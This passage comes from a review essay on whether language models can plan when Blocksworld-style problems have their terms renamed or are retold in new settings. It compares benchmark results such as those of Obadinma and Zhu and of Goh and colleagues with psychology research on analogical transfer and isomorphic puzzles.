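Qwen always attempted a plan. It failed more often as the renaming went on because more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the state it had reached. The 40 problems and their shortest plans were the same in every row, so Debnath and colleagues attribute the entire drop in its success rate to how easily the model could interpret the words.

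Some of the failed plans may have been sound apart from a familiar word in the wrong place, because the researchers failed any plan that used an action name not in the renamed rules. For example, if the renamed action for "stack" is "act3", and Qwen finds the right sequence of moves but writes "stack" in one line, the plan fails. This mistake isn't possible in the first row, where "stack" is the correct name. The researchers do not say how many failures were of this kind.

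The gradual decline does not favour either explanation. Each replacement removes a familiar word that a model may rely on and adds an unfamiliar one that it has to learn, so scores should fall steadily under both. (With 40 instances, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little.) The last row is more informative, because Qwen kept about three-fifths of its original score when no familiar predicate or action name was left. It therefore cannot have been relying only on memorised plans worded in terms of blocks. It did still have one clue, since the fully renamed prompt printed in the paper begins with the comment "Blocks planning domain".

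A second comparison in the same paper gave the opposite result for one model. On separately generated sets of 40 instances, Qwen2.5-72B solved 30% in the original wording and 35% in the disguise. Two smaller models did worse on the disguised set: Gemma2-9B fell from 40% to 27.5%, and Qwen2.5-14B from 40% to 0%. The researchers say they cannot explain the larger Qwen's result. Because the two sets contain different problems, the comparison is weak evidence about renaming. Qwen2.5-72B scored 67.5% on one set of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 30% on another, so the choice of instances can easily affect scores more than the wording does.

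Renaming may also hurt a model's performance on tasks that don't require it to produce a plan. Debnath and colleagues showed Qwen 20 examples from other domains with their shortest plan lengths, then asked it to rate the difficulty of problems from 0 to 100. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect ordering) between its ratings and the true plan lengths was 0.845 on ordinary Blocksworld and 0.723 on the disguised set. A standard planning formula that ignores names did slightly better on the disguised set than on the ordinary one, so the disguised problems themselves were not harder to rank. The researchers suggest that Qwen had trouble parsing the scrambled names, but they did not test this by renaming the same problems.

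### Different unfamiliar words do different amounts of damage

In November 2026, Obadinma and Zhu published results that make it hard to believe that models cannot plan without familiar words. If that were the problem, one unrelated vocabulary should be about as bad as another. They chose three tasks that are easy for strong models, so that the difficulty of the planning would not obscure the effect of the names. In Go To Object, an agent on a small grid has to reach a particular object. In Unlock, it has to fetch a key and open a door. The third task is Blocksworld. They described the tasks in English and used a symbolic solver to confirm that each renamed problem could still be solved.

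They tested four vocabularies: the original, random English words, names from a small language model prompted to be deceptive, and optimised names. To produce the optimised names, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly when a stronger model failed to plan using its names. The table gives the percentage of valid plans from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, each given one attempt and no solved example.

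| Task | Model | Original | Random words | Prompted names | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go To Object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 57 | 29 |
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 77 | 60 |
| Unlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 63 | 14 |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 70 | 16 |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |

DeepSeek-R1's score in Go To Object fell by 3 percentage points when random words replaced the original names, and by 68 when optimised names did. Neither set of names is related to the task, so a score under renaming depends heavily on which names the researchers chose. The optimised names show close to the worst case because training selected them for causing failure.

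Models sometimes did better with deliberately deceptive names than with random ones. In Blocksworld, o4-mini solved 72% of the problems with deceptive names and 44% with random words, and Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b also did better with the deceptive names. The small model that generated these names had the task description, so perhaps they kept some of the original meaning.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces suggest that a renamed problem can be harder for a model when it cannot tell the new names apart. In one optimised version of Blocksworld, "stack" became "glowingspork" and "on" became "fragilebottles". R1 tracked the facts without difficulty and found a valid plan. In another, "on" became "suddenlyfurnacesundermine", and the blocks had names like "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically". R1 wrote, "Perhaps the objects are not what I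 think", and submitted a plan whose first action it had already found to be impossible. Both vocabularies are nonsense, but the names in the second are longer and share many of their parts. Two traces cannot establish that this caused the failure, though Świechowski and colleagues suspected a similar problem with "term1" and "term2" in their study of game rules.

How strange the text is overall does not seem to matter much. Obadinma and Zhu measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. In Go To Object, the optimised vocabularies that R1 failed with had an average perplexity of 16.0, slightly below the 17.5 of those it coped with. Random words gave 17.0 and did little harm to its performance. R1's reasoning traces changed more than the text did. Phrases such as "wait" or "actually" appeared 61 times on average in its traces for the original task, but only 4 times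 with the optimised vocabularies it failed with. R1 seems to have stopped checking its work, rather than searching carefully and finding nothing.

The best evidence that renaming makes problems harder for a model to understand comes from a method called LLMFP. The language model turns the problem into a formal program, and in Blocksworld a solver then searches for the plan. With this method, R1 succeeded on 72% of Blocksworld problems in the original wording, 36% with random words and 30% with optimised names. Since R1 did not have to search, it must have misunderstood the renamed rules or written them down wrongly, unless the familiar names had helped it recall a ready-made program for Blocksworld. o4-mini succeeded on only 20% with this method even in the original wording, so its results add little.

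R1 could also correct many of its failed plans. When it was given up to three attempts and shown each failed plan before trying again, its score in Blocksworld under the optimised names rose from 33% to 76%. GPT-4 had repaired few of its failed plans under the deceptive disguise, even with more attempts and more detailed feedback. The two experiments used different names and instances, but R1 clearly repaired a larger share of its failures.

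### Decoding first and planning afterwards

Obadinma and Zhu then separated the reading task from the planning task. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a task description in an optimised vocabulary, told it that someone had corrupted the names, and asked for a sensible one-word replacement for every action, predicate and object. R1 had to work out each name's meaning from the rules in which it appeared, but did not yet have to plan. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each replacement had the same function as the original name, so "rotate_left" would count as a match for "turn_left". Finally, the researchers rewrote the task in the recovered words and tested planning again.

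In Go To Object, R1 recovered what most of the symbols stood for. It did so at a high rate even for the vocabularies that had defeated its planning, and it then planned well in the recovered words. The researchers give exact figures for o4-mini in this task and for both models in Blocksworld:

| Task and model | Valid plans with optimised names | Valid plans after translation | Valid plans in the original wording | Matching names before translation | Matching names after |
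|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go To Object, o4-mini | 60% | 98% | 100% | 9% | 82% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 40% | 64% | 92% | 34% | 49% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 55% | 89% | 30% | 53% |

So a model could fail a disguised task even if it can decode the words and can plan once it has decoded them. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that models struggle to do both at once, which is close to what critics of PlanBench had said. In Go To Object, separating decoding from planning removed nearly all of o4-mini's performance loss.

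The Blocksworld result is weaker than it looks. Translation restored only 22 of the 56 percentage points R1 had lost. The judge was also lenient, accepting any everyday object, or even "object_a", as a match for a block. Blocks account for 5 of the 14 names in the task, which probably explains why about a third of the names "matched" before translation. The rise in matches from 30% to 53% is about three more names out of 14, so R1 may have recovered well under half of the action and predicate names. Planning improved more than this would suggest, perhaps because a replacement can help by making sense in context, even if it differs from the original word.

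In a similar experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the key to the disguise, but most of the gap remained. However, GPT-4 had to translate the problem, plan and translate the plan back within one reply, whereas R1 and o4-mini decoded the problem separately and gave their plans in the recovered words. The newer models are also much stronger, so the procedure alone does not explain the difference in results.

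All of this is also consistent with the retrieval view. Translation makes the text easier to read, but it also restores familiar words like "lift" and "holding", which could prompt a plan the model half remembers. Telling the two explanations apart would require replacing the difficult names with short, distinct labels that still mean nothing. If performance recovered with those labels, that would suggest the burden of reading had caused the failure, while continued failure would suggest the missing meanings had. Obadinma and Zhu did not include this condition.

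### Better scores from the same random strings

*Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (Goh, Kos and Goel, February 2026) comes nearer to it by leaving the names alone and changing how the prompt presents the rules. The study used Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK), a scheme that Goel and others had developed for describing how intelligent systems work. A task entry describes a goal and the conditions before and after it, a method entry describes how to achieve the goal, and knowledge entries define the objects and relations involved. The researchers replaced the usual description of the rules in PlanBench's Blocksworld prompts with these entries, written in JSON, a data format familiar to programmers.

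The table shows the percentage of correct plans with the usual plain-text prompt and then with TMK.

| Model | Original wording | Deceptive disguise | Random disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6 → 39.7 | 0 → 3.8 | 0 → 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 → 45.3 | 0 → 5.5 | 0.8 → 4.8 |
| o1-mini | 56.7 → 57.0 | 19.1 → 16.8 | 9.3 → 27.0 |
| o1 | 95.7 → 98.5 | 74.3 → 83.3 | 31.5 → 97.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.3 → 99.7 | 98.1 → 98.3 | 92.5 → 99.0 |

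With the plain prompt, o1 did much better under the deceptive disguise than with random strings. With TMK, the order reversed. Its score with random strings tripled, coming within about a point of its score in the original wording, while its score under the deceptive disguise was still 15 points below the original. Goh and colleagues think that the code-like layout led o1 to treat the strings as variables, as a programmer would, and that misleading English words continued to interfere. They could not observe this because OpenAI does not show o1's reasoning, but it is a sensible explanation of the scores.

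If the figures hold up, o1's original 31.5% was a poor measure of its ability to plan without familiar words, because the TMK prompt used equally meaningless strings and changed only the description around them. The result also suggests that learning new symbols and ignoring misleading meanings are separate difficulties, since TMK nearly removed the first for o1 but only reduced the second.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The TMK prompts included a solved example, while Goh and colleagues mostly compared them with published scores from prompts without one. They argue that this makes no difference, because examples tended to lower scores with the plain prompt. They also wrote a more tolerant program for extracting answers from the random version, because models often added English words to their plans. It would accept a line that gave the right string followed by "stack". If the scores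 for the plain prompt came from a stricter program, part of the improvement comes from the more tolerant marking. A TMK description also breaks the problem into goals and methods that people worked out in advance, so it may have helped with the planning as well as the reading.

The new layout changed little for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which still scored below 6% in either disguise, compared with about 40% or more in the original wording. The clearer presentation therefore helped o1 much more than it helped the models on which the retrieval argument was originally based. GPT-5 scored 98.1% under the deceptive disguise and 92.5% under the random one with the plain prompt alone, which left little room for a new layout to help.

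### Whether interpreting symbols is part of reasoning

Defenders of renaming reply that a rule should apply whatever names it uses, so working out what an unfamiliar symbol does is part of reasoning from rules. On this view, a reader who needs the word "stack" to follow the rule for stacking has not fully grasped the rule.

Obadinma and Zhu develop the reply by imagining two planners that score equally well on ordinary problems. One keeps track of the state and searches for a plan, while the other relies on associations between words. Only changing the vocabulary will distinguish them. They also list settings where names really are arbitrary, so a planner has to cope with meaningless ones. A company may offer hundreds of software functions under machine-generated identifiers, a robot may learn actions that nobody has labelled, and a theorem prover may use whatever symbols its user defines.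 Obadinma and Zhu regard renamed tests as a complement to ordinary ones, not a replacement.

This is convincing as an account of what a reliable planner should be able to do. A model that solves 89% of Blocksworld problems with one set of names and 33% with another does not plan reliably from stated rules, even if the second set was hard to read. A symbolic planner would have solved all of the problems. Random vocabularies are the better guide to practical use, because machine-generated names are rarely designed to confuse, though someone tampering with the names might choose confusing ones.

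But the retrieval argument has a stronger conclusion, that a model which fails under a disguise succeeded in the original wording by retrieval. Whether that follows depends on why the model failed. Unlike either of the two imaginary planners, a model might track states and search properly once it has understood the rules, but often misunderstand them when the names are strange. It would fail the renamed test, as the planner that relies on associations would, even though it really does plan when the problem is about ordinary blocks. DeepSeek-R1's results with the solver and o1's results with TMK suggest that some models are at least partly like this.

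Obadinma and Zhu compare their method to testing a vision system on blurred pictures, and the comparison shows the limit of the reply. If a system cannot recognise a blurred cat, it is sensitive to blur, but this does not show that it was guessing when it recognised the cat in a sharp picture. There is other reason to suspect GPT-4 of guessing, since it did so badly even with a key and with repeated feedback. For the reasoning models, a lower score on disguised problems shows that they depend on the wording, but not how they plan when the wording is familiar.

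## The view that transfer is tested by retelling the whole problem

On this view, retelling the whole problem is a better test than renaming its terms for finding out whether a solver has grasped its structure. A solver who fails on a disguised problem may have been confused by the vocabulary, whereas the wording of an analogue makes ordinary sense. Anyone who understands why block C has to come off block A before A can move should also see why wagon C has to leave the siding before wagon A.

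Cognitive psychologists began retelling puzzles in the 1970s to learn what people carry over from one setting to another. In some experiments, they compared how long people took to solve different versions. In others, they gave the same person two versions in turn and measured transfer, the use of something learned on one problem to solve another.

### Monsters, globes and discs

In the Tower of Hanoi, discs of different sizes sit on three pegs. The solver moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In 1976 and 1977, Herbert Simon and John Hayes published retellings of the puzzle in which three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes. Each monster wants a globe that matches its size. In the Move version, the monsters pass globes to one another. In the Change version, each monster keeps its globe and makes it grow or shrink.

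| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| a disc | a globe | a monster with its globe |
| a peg | a monster | a globe size |
| move a disc to another peg | pass a globe to another monster | change a globe to another size |
| only the smallest disc on a peg may move | a monster may pass only the largest globe it holds | if several globes are the same size, only the largest monster among their holders may change its globe |
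| a disc may not join a smaller disc | a globe may not go to a monster holding a larger one | a globe may not take the size of a globe that a larger monster holds |

The size order is reversed, so the largest globe in Move and the largest monster in Change both correspond to the smallest disc. With three discs or three globes, each version has 27 possible states. The disc version must start and end with one disc on each peg to match the monster versions exactly. Every plan for one version then translates into a plan for the others.

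People took about twice as long to solve the Change version as the Move version. Kenneth Kotovsky joined Hayes and Simon to study a wider range of versions, and they published the results in 1985 in "Why Are Some Problems Hard?". The hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with discs and pegs.

All the versions have the same states and moves, so the amount of searching cannot explain the difference in difficulty. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon attributed it to how hard the rules were to learn and how much the solver had to keep in mind. People typically wandered among the states for a long time, then reached the goal in a short run of good moves. That run began once they could plan two moves together, which meant holding the rules and an imagined position in memory at the same time. Rules that were awkward to apply used up that memory and delayed the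 start of the run.

The Change rules are awkward to apply. To check a move, the solver has to find the globes of equal size, compare the monsters holding them, and then imagine a globe at its new size. With real discs, the upper disc blocks the ones below, so the solver doesn't have to remember that those can't be moved. A screen also keeps track of the current position, which may be why the people in *Thinking With a Mouse* solved the Change puzzle faster on screen than on paper.

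These results count against the test of reasoning that Valmeekam and colleagues used in 2023, which requires that performance not change at all with a problem's wording. A symbolic planner meets that standard, but people do not, even though someone who works through the Change puzzle is plainly reasoning about it. The standard is reasonable for a planning program but wrong as a description of how people reason.

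The psychologists measured time, however, while PlanBench counts valid plans. A person who needs 16 times as long may still get every problem right. So the human results are a better excuse for a model like o1-preview, which slowed down under the disguise but still solved many of the problems, than for GPT-4, which failed almost completely.

### Two river crossings

Stephen Reed, George Ernst and Ranan Banerji ran an early test of transfer in 1974 with two puzzles about crossing a river in a boat that holds two people. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. In the other, three married couples must cross, and no wife may be with other men unless her husband is there too.

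The two puzzles are not strictly isomorphic, even when husbands are matched with missionaries and wives with cannibals. Every arrangement that the couples' rule permits is also safe for the missionaries. If wives outnumbered husbands on a bank with at least one man, some wife would be there without her own husband, which the rule forbids. The reverse does not hold, because a missionary can share a bank with any cannibal, but a husband can share one with another man's wife only if her husband is there too. The couples' puzzle also distinguishes between individuals, so several of its states correspond to a single state of the missionaries' puzzle. Psychologists call such a pair homomorphic. A plan for the couples always works for the missionaries, but a plan for the missionaries can fail for the couples if the wrong people get into the boat.

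Gick and Holyoak (1980) summarise the outcome in *Analogical Problem Solving*. Solving one puzzle did not help people with the other unless the experimenters explained which characters corresponded to which. Most participants said they made little or no use of the first puzzle when working on the second. The imperfect match between the puzzles may have reduced the benefit, but it cannot fully explain the failure to transfer, since people did benefit once they knew the correspondence.

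Experiments with structurally identical puzzles found more transfer. Hayes and Simon found that practice on one version of the Tower of Hanoi helped with another. Luger and Bauer (1978) also reported in *Transfer effects in isomorphic problem situations* that recent experience with a structurally identical problem significantly affected performance.

The benefit can take time to appear. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practised on a Move puzzle and then solved a Change puzzle several times. Practice gave them no advantage on the first attempt, but it did by the third. The researchers suggest that people had mainly learned the order in which to pursue subgoals and could not apply it immediately to the new puzzle. A test that allowed only one attempt at the retold puzzle would have missed this transfer.

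### The general and the tumour

The best-known experiments on analogy use a different kind of problem. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

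Before attempting the problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small units, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. The table shows how many students in each group then proposed converging rays, counting incomplete versions of the idea.

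| What the students read first | Told that it might help? | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 8% of 50 |
| The general's attack | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| A parade with the same troop movements | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| The attack and two unrelated stories, from memory | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| The attack and two unrelated stories, from memory | No | 20% of 15 |

The last two groups did the same memory exercise, which was presented as a separate experiment. They recalled the story about equally well, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. The only difference was that one group's instructions said one of the stories might give a hint, without saying which story or how it related to the tumour. In the group without this hint, 12 of the 15 students said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. Three students in that group proposed converging rays, but two of them gave only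 partial solutions and said they had not considered the stories, so perhaps only one student spotted the analogy and used it.

These groups were small, but a further experiment gave a similar result. When students memorised only the general's story, 43% found the solution without a hint, and the total rose to 76% after they were told to try the story. Reading the story partway through work on the tumour problem did not make students more likely to notice the connection.

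Noticing that an old problem is relevant is therefore a separate step from applying it. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, divide the use of an analogy into four steps. The solver forms a mental picture of both problems, picks out the old one as relevant, works out which parts correspond, and extends the correspondence to produce a solution. A hint that the old problem is relevant supplies only the second step. If the solver succeeds with the hint and fails without it, the solver's difficulty was in noticing that the old problem was relevant.

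A language model's failure on an analogue is therefore ambiguous in the same way. The model may not have connected the railway yard with Blocksworld, or it may have made the connection and been unable to use it. Telling it that the wagons behave like blocks would help show which happened.

But unlike a planning task, the tumour problem has no list of permitted actions, and few people solve it without help, so most solvers need the general's story. A prompt about the railway yard can state all the rules, so a solver can plan from them without noticing the similarity to the blocks problem. Only a solver that depends on remembered solutions has to recognise the old problem first.

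Gick and Holyoak were cautious about extending their results to puzzles that require a series of exact steps. They suspected that working out the correspondences between such puzzles might overload memory, and cited river-crossing puzzles as a case where people had failed to transfer what they learned.

### What makes an old problem come to mind

Another experiment by Holyoak and Koh shows that noticing an analogy and applying it depend on different kinds of similarity. Its story about a broken light bulb came from a student who took part in Gick and Holyoak's research. While explaining how he had solved the tumour problem, he recalled an advertisement about mending expensive bulbs with lasers aimed from several angles.

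Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of the story, each with the same solution, and gave each to 15 or 16 students before the tumour problem. The tool was either a laser or ultrasound. A laser is more like an X-ray, but the solution works with either. The obstacle was either that a strong beam would break the glass, as a strong ray would damage healthy tissue, or that no single machine was powerful enough. The beams need to come from different directions only in the versions with fragile glass.

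| Story | Solved before the hint | Solved by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the tool reduced success about as much as changing the obstacle. After the hint, the tool no longer mattered, with overall success at 68% for the laser stories and 64% for the ultrasound ones. The obstacle still mattered, with overall success at 78% for fragile glass and 54% for weak machines. Superficial resemblance had helped students think of the story, but whether they could use it depended on how well its causes and constraints matched those of the problem.

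Holyoak and Koh warn against concluding that surface details never affect the later steps, since they changed only one such detail. They cite an earlier experiment in which a seemingly minor surface difference made six-year-olds less able to use an analogy even when told to. Their own first experiment shows that people can sometimes make the connection unaided. Of the students who had read about the tumour problem in their psychology textbook several days earlier, 81% solved the light-bulb problem, compared with 10% of those whose textbook did not include it.

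More often, people don't notice distant analogies. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) observe that beginners in statistics or programming often use worked examples as guides, but spontaneous transfer is much rarer between fields that look different.

### Structure-mapping theory

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) describes what an analogy carries over. It distinguishes attributes, which describe a single object, from relations, which connect two or more. When people compare electricity to flowing water, they ignore the water's wetness and match the relation between pressure and flow to the relation between voltage and current. The theory also predicts that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, over isolated matches. Gentner and Markman (1997) extend the theory from analogy to ordinary judgements of similarity.

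Based on the theory, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) predicted that people would judge a match between two stories as sound when the stories shared relations, especially causal ones, but would be reminded of an old story mainly by surface features such as similar objects. To test this, they had people read a large set of stories and later gave them new ones that might bring the old ones to mind. In their review of the tumour experiments, Gentner and colleagues attribute the missed analogies to a failure to access the story, since most people could use it after a hint.

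*Analogical Processing* (Skorstad, Falkenhainer and Gentner, 1987) compared people's responses with those of a computer program that implements the theory. The program reproduced both patterns on the stories people had read, rating shared relations highest for soundness and surface matches highest for ease of recall.

Holyoak and Koh disagree with Gentner about which features of a problem are surface and which are structural. They count a feature as structural if it affects whether the solver can reach the goal, however many objects it involves. In Blocksworld, "Block A is clear" describes one object, so under a strict reading of Gentner's theory it would be an attribute, which an analogy can drop. But a block that is not clear cannot be moved, so an analogue without that fact would have different solutions. Holyoak and Koh's causal definition is therefore safer for planning problems.

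The theory also helps explain why a disguise and an analogue test different things. Gick and Holyoak describe a distant analogy as one in which the objects differ but the corresponding relations are similar. The railway yard fits this description because blocks become wagons, but "on" and "directly in front of" both describe one thing blocking access to another. Mystery Blocksworld, by contrast, hardly changes the objects but replaces the relation "on" with the unrelated "craves". A solver can then match the two versions only by how each relation appears in the preconditions and effects of the actions. People normally have more information than that when they draw an analogy, so their success with analogies gives little reason to expect success with a disguise.

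### How much the new setting helps

An analogue's main weakness as a test is that its setting can supply the answer. Someone who can picture a dead-end siding can solve the railway problem by imagining the yard, without using anything learned from blocks. A correct plan then shows that the solver can plan in a railway yard, but not that it understands the structure the two problems share.

There is evidence that a familiar setting helps people both solve a problem and carry over what they learn to later versions. Psychologists compared three versions of the Tower of Hanoi with the same solution: the usual discs, an exchange of clothes, and a tea ceremony, which was unfamiliar to the participants. People did as well with the clothes as with the discs, but worse with the tea ceremony, where their performance also fell as the demands on memory increased. Practice helped them on later versions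 only when it was with the discs or the clothes.

The monster puzzles give less help of this kind. Their sentences are clear and their words have the usual meanings, but general knowledge about monsters does not suggest the rule that only the largest globe may change hands. A version like this avoids the strange language of Mystery Blocksworld without making the rules easy to guess. People may still take a long time to solve it, as they did with the monster puzzles, so a lower score on it would not prove that the solver had failed to understand the structure.

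A familiar setting can also mislead. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to suggest their own ways to capture the fortress before they tackled the tumour. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down one road, one after another, 10 later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. The students had carried over a reasonable plan for soldiers, but it does not work for the tumour because rays applied this way affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

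A correct answer also doesn't show that a solver has matched the two problems in full. In the parade story, the general sends troops down many roads to impress a dictator, with no enemy to defeat and no mines to avoid. Yet 49% of the students who read it proposed converging rays. Gick and Holyoak think that people can sometimes take the solution directly from a story without working out how the rest corresponds. The figure was 76% for the attack story, which matches the problem more closely, so the further correspondences did help.

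The psychologists addressed these difficulties with a control group, which showed how often students solved the medical problem without a story to draw on. Only 8% of students who had read no story proposed converging rays, compared with 76% of those who had read about the attack, so the medical setting alone cannot explain the higher rate.

A language model has usually read about both railways and blocks during training. Researchers can measure how much a solved Blocksworld problem improves the model's plans for the railway yard by including it in some prompts and not others. This comparison would not show how far the model was already relying on other block problems it had seen, or on what it knows about trains.

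## How language models do when the whole problem is retold

Researchers have retold many kinds of problem for language models, but only a few of their experiments involve planning. The largest matched comparison uses optimisation problems, which ask for the best of many permitted answers. Other experiments use logic puzzles or science questions. All of them keep some of the original problem's structure and change its setting, but they differ in what else they change, and some don't test the model on the original wording.

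### Planning tasks in a new setting

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* tests a planning system made of several copies of GPT-4, each with its own job, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi that uses numbers in lists. Three lists replace the pegs, and larger numbers stand for smaller discs, so a number can join a list only if it is larger than every number already there. The goal is to get every number into the third list in ascending order. The researchers needed a text version, and they avoided discs and pegs because GPT-4 had probably read about the famous puzzle in training.

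The researchers made 26 problems with three numbers, which is enough to start once from every arrangement except the goal. They also made 80 problems with four numbers. When a prompt included solved examples, the examples always had three numbers.

| Prompt or system | Solved, three numbers | Illegal moves, three numbers | Solved, four numbers | Illegal moves, four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
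| GPT-4, no example | 11% | 30% | 2% | 50% |
| GPT-4, two solved examples | 46% | 12% | 1% | 41% |
| GPT-4, two examples with reasoning | 42% | 22% | 5% | 39% |
| The modular system | 74% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

The researchers report no scores for the same problems with discs and pegs, so GPT-4's 11% doesn't show that the retelling made the puzzle harder. GPT-4 might have done just as badly with the original.

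Other results from the same experiment suggest that failure to recall the familiar method was not GPT-4's main problem. When the researchers added a description of the standard strategy, which treats clearing the way for the largest disc as a smaller puzzle of the same kind, GPT-4's score rose from 11% to 23% without examples and stayed at 46% with them. Without an example, nearly a third of GPT-4's moves broke rules stated in the prompt. The modular system, in which one copy of GPT-4 only checked proposed moves, made no illegal moves. When the researchers removed that copy, 31% of the moves were illegal.

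In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) asked language models to find routes through graphs, which are sets of points with connections between some of them. The points can be rooms, people with social ties, or related objects, depending on the setting. The shape of the graph and the question about it vary separately, so researchers can estimate the effect of each. Momennejad and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, and concluded that the results "do not support the idea of emergent out-of-the-box planning ability".

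These settings are all ordinary ones that differ from the original, so strange wording is unlikely to have caused the failures. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* includes some of the same tasks, set only in rooms. Without examples, GPT-4 found a valid route in 75% of problems when the shortest one took two steps, 40% when it took three and 20% when it took four. Models often planned to walk between unconnected rooms, even though they could recognise such a route as impossible when asked about it separately. GPT-4's illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi look like the same weakness.

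### Blocksworld as a graph

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), comes closest of these studies to a matched test of planning. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in PDDL, and then the same problems as changes to a graph. The graph is a path-star, in which each tower becomes a chain of points, or nodes, leading out from a central root.

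| Blocksworld | Graph |
|---|---|
| the table | the root node |
| block y is on block x | an arrow leads from node x to node y |
| x is clear | x is a leaf (no arrow leads out of it) |
| the hand | the transfer node, which has room for one arrow |
| unstack x from y | detach x from y |
| put down x | attach x to the root |
| pick up x | detach x from the root |
| stack x on y | attach x to y |

Bohnet and colleagues derived each graph problem from a Blocksworld problem, so the instances match. The solved example in the prompt is also translated from the Blocksworld version. The graph version needs one extra rule, that a node can't be attached to itself, because a node in transfer still counts as a leaf, whereas a block in the hand doesn't count as clear.

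The graph version is an analogue of the blocks problem because its words still have relevant meanings. Bohnet and colleagues call it "obfuscated" and argue that it removes the hints in the block vocabulary, but "root", "leaf" and "attach" keep their computing meanings. Anyone familiar with tree diagrams knows, for example, that removing a leaf leaves the rest intact. The graph version can therefore show whether Gemini needs block vocabulary to solve the problem, but not whether it could solve it without meaningful words.

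Gemini solved about as many problems in one form as in the other:

| What makes the problems harder | Problems | Solved as blocks | Solved as a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers, with one block to retrieve | 48 | 13 | 14 |
| More towers, with one block to retrieve from each | 43 | 14 | 13 |
| Taller towers, more towers and more blocks to retrieve | 33 | 16 | 14 |

In total, 43 of the 124 problems were solved as blocks and 41 as a graph. The totals are low because the problems get larger until almost nothing can solve them. For some, even the shortest plan has more than a thousand steps.

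However, Gemini often solved different problems in the two forms. In the last set, it solved all of the 15 easiest problems as blocks but only 8 of them as graphs. Of the 18 hardest, it solved 1 as blocks and 6 as graphs. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the two forms draw on partly different ways of reasoning. They may be right, but they report only one plan per problem in each form, and near the limit of its ability Gemini might also solve different problems on a second attempt at the same wording.

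Most of the failures with graphs in that set look like slips. Of the 19 failed plans, 12 had exactly as many steps as the shortest valid plan, which would be unlikely if Gemini had misunderstood the task. Gemini's valid plans were also less efficient in the graph form. In the set with increasing numbers of towers, 9 of its 14 valid plans for blocks were as short as possible, compared with 5 of its 13 for graphs. Seven of the longer graph plans had exactly two extra steps, probably because of one needless move.

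The two prompts also differ in format, since the block version is a PDDL file and the graph version explains its rules in English. Format alone can have a large effect. In *SpatialBench*, a set of maze problems from 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of small mazes given as a list of text symbols but 34% of the same kind of maze given as a drawn grid. If Gemini 3 Pro found the English rules easier to follow than PDDL, they could have hidden a drop in performance caused by the new setting.

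### Optimisation problems in everyday dress

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, matched their versions more carefully, but their problems involve optimisation rather than planning. The answer is a selection, a grouping or an order, and there are no actions with preconditions. They gave each of three standard computer science problems three "costumes", everyday stories with the same mathematics.

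| Textbook problem | Costumes |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring: colour the nodes with as few colours as possible, so that connected nodes differ | dividing friends among parties so that no exes meet; putting students in groups without their friends; giving opponents in a tournament separate warm-up rooms |
| Knapsack: pack the most valuable items within a weight limit | choosing which customers to serve at a lemonade stand; choosing sights in Paris; buying party decorations |
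| Travelling salesman: find the shortest round trip through all the cities | ordering daily tasks; varying an exercise schedule; seating diplomats round a table |

Duchnowski and colleagues presented the same random instances in every version, but the costumed prompts are longer. The prompt about exes is about 60% longer than the textbook prompt for the same graph. The researchers consider the differences in length too small to explain the results, but these differences could account for part of a small gap in performance between versions.

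Each problem also has an inverted version, which keeps the textbook vocabulary and reverses a rule. In inverted graph colouring, two nodes must differ if they are *not* connected. The researchers changed each instance to compensate, so that the best answer stayed the same or could be read off directly:

- In graph colouring, they connected exactly those nodes that had been unconnected. The same pairs of nodes must therefore differ in colour.
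- In the knapsack problem, the task is to pack the least valuable items that weigh at least W − C, where W is the weight of all the items and C the original limit. The right answer is now the set of items left behind in the original, because those weigh at least W − C exactly when the packed items weigh no more than C.
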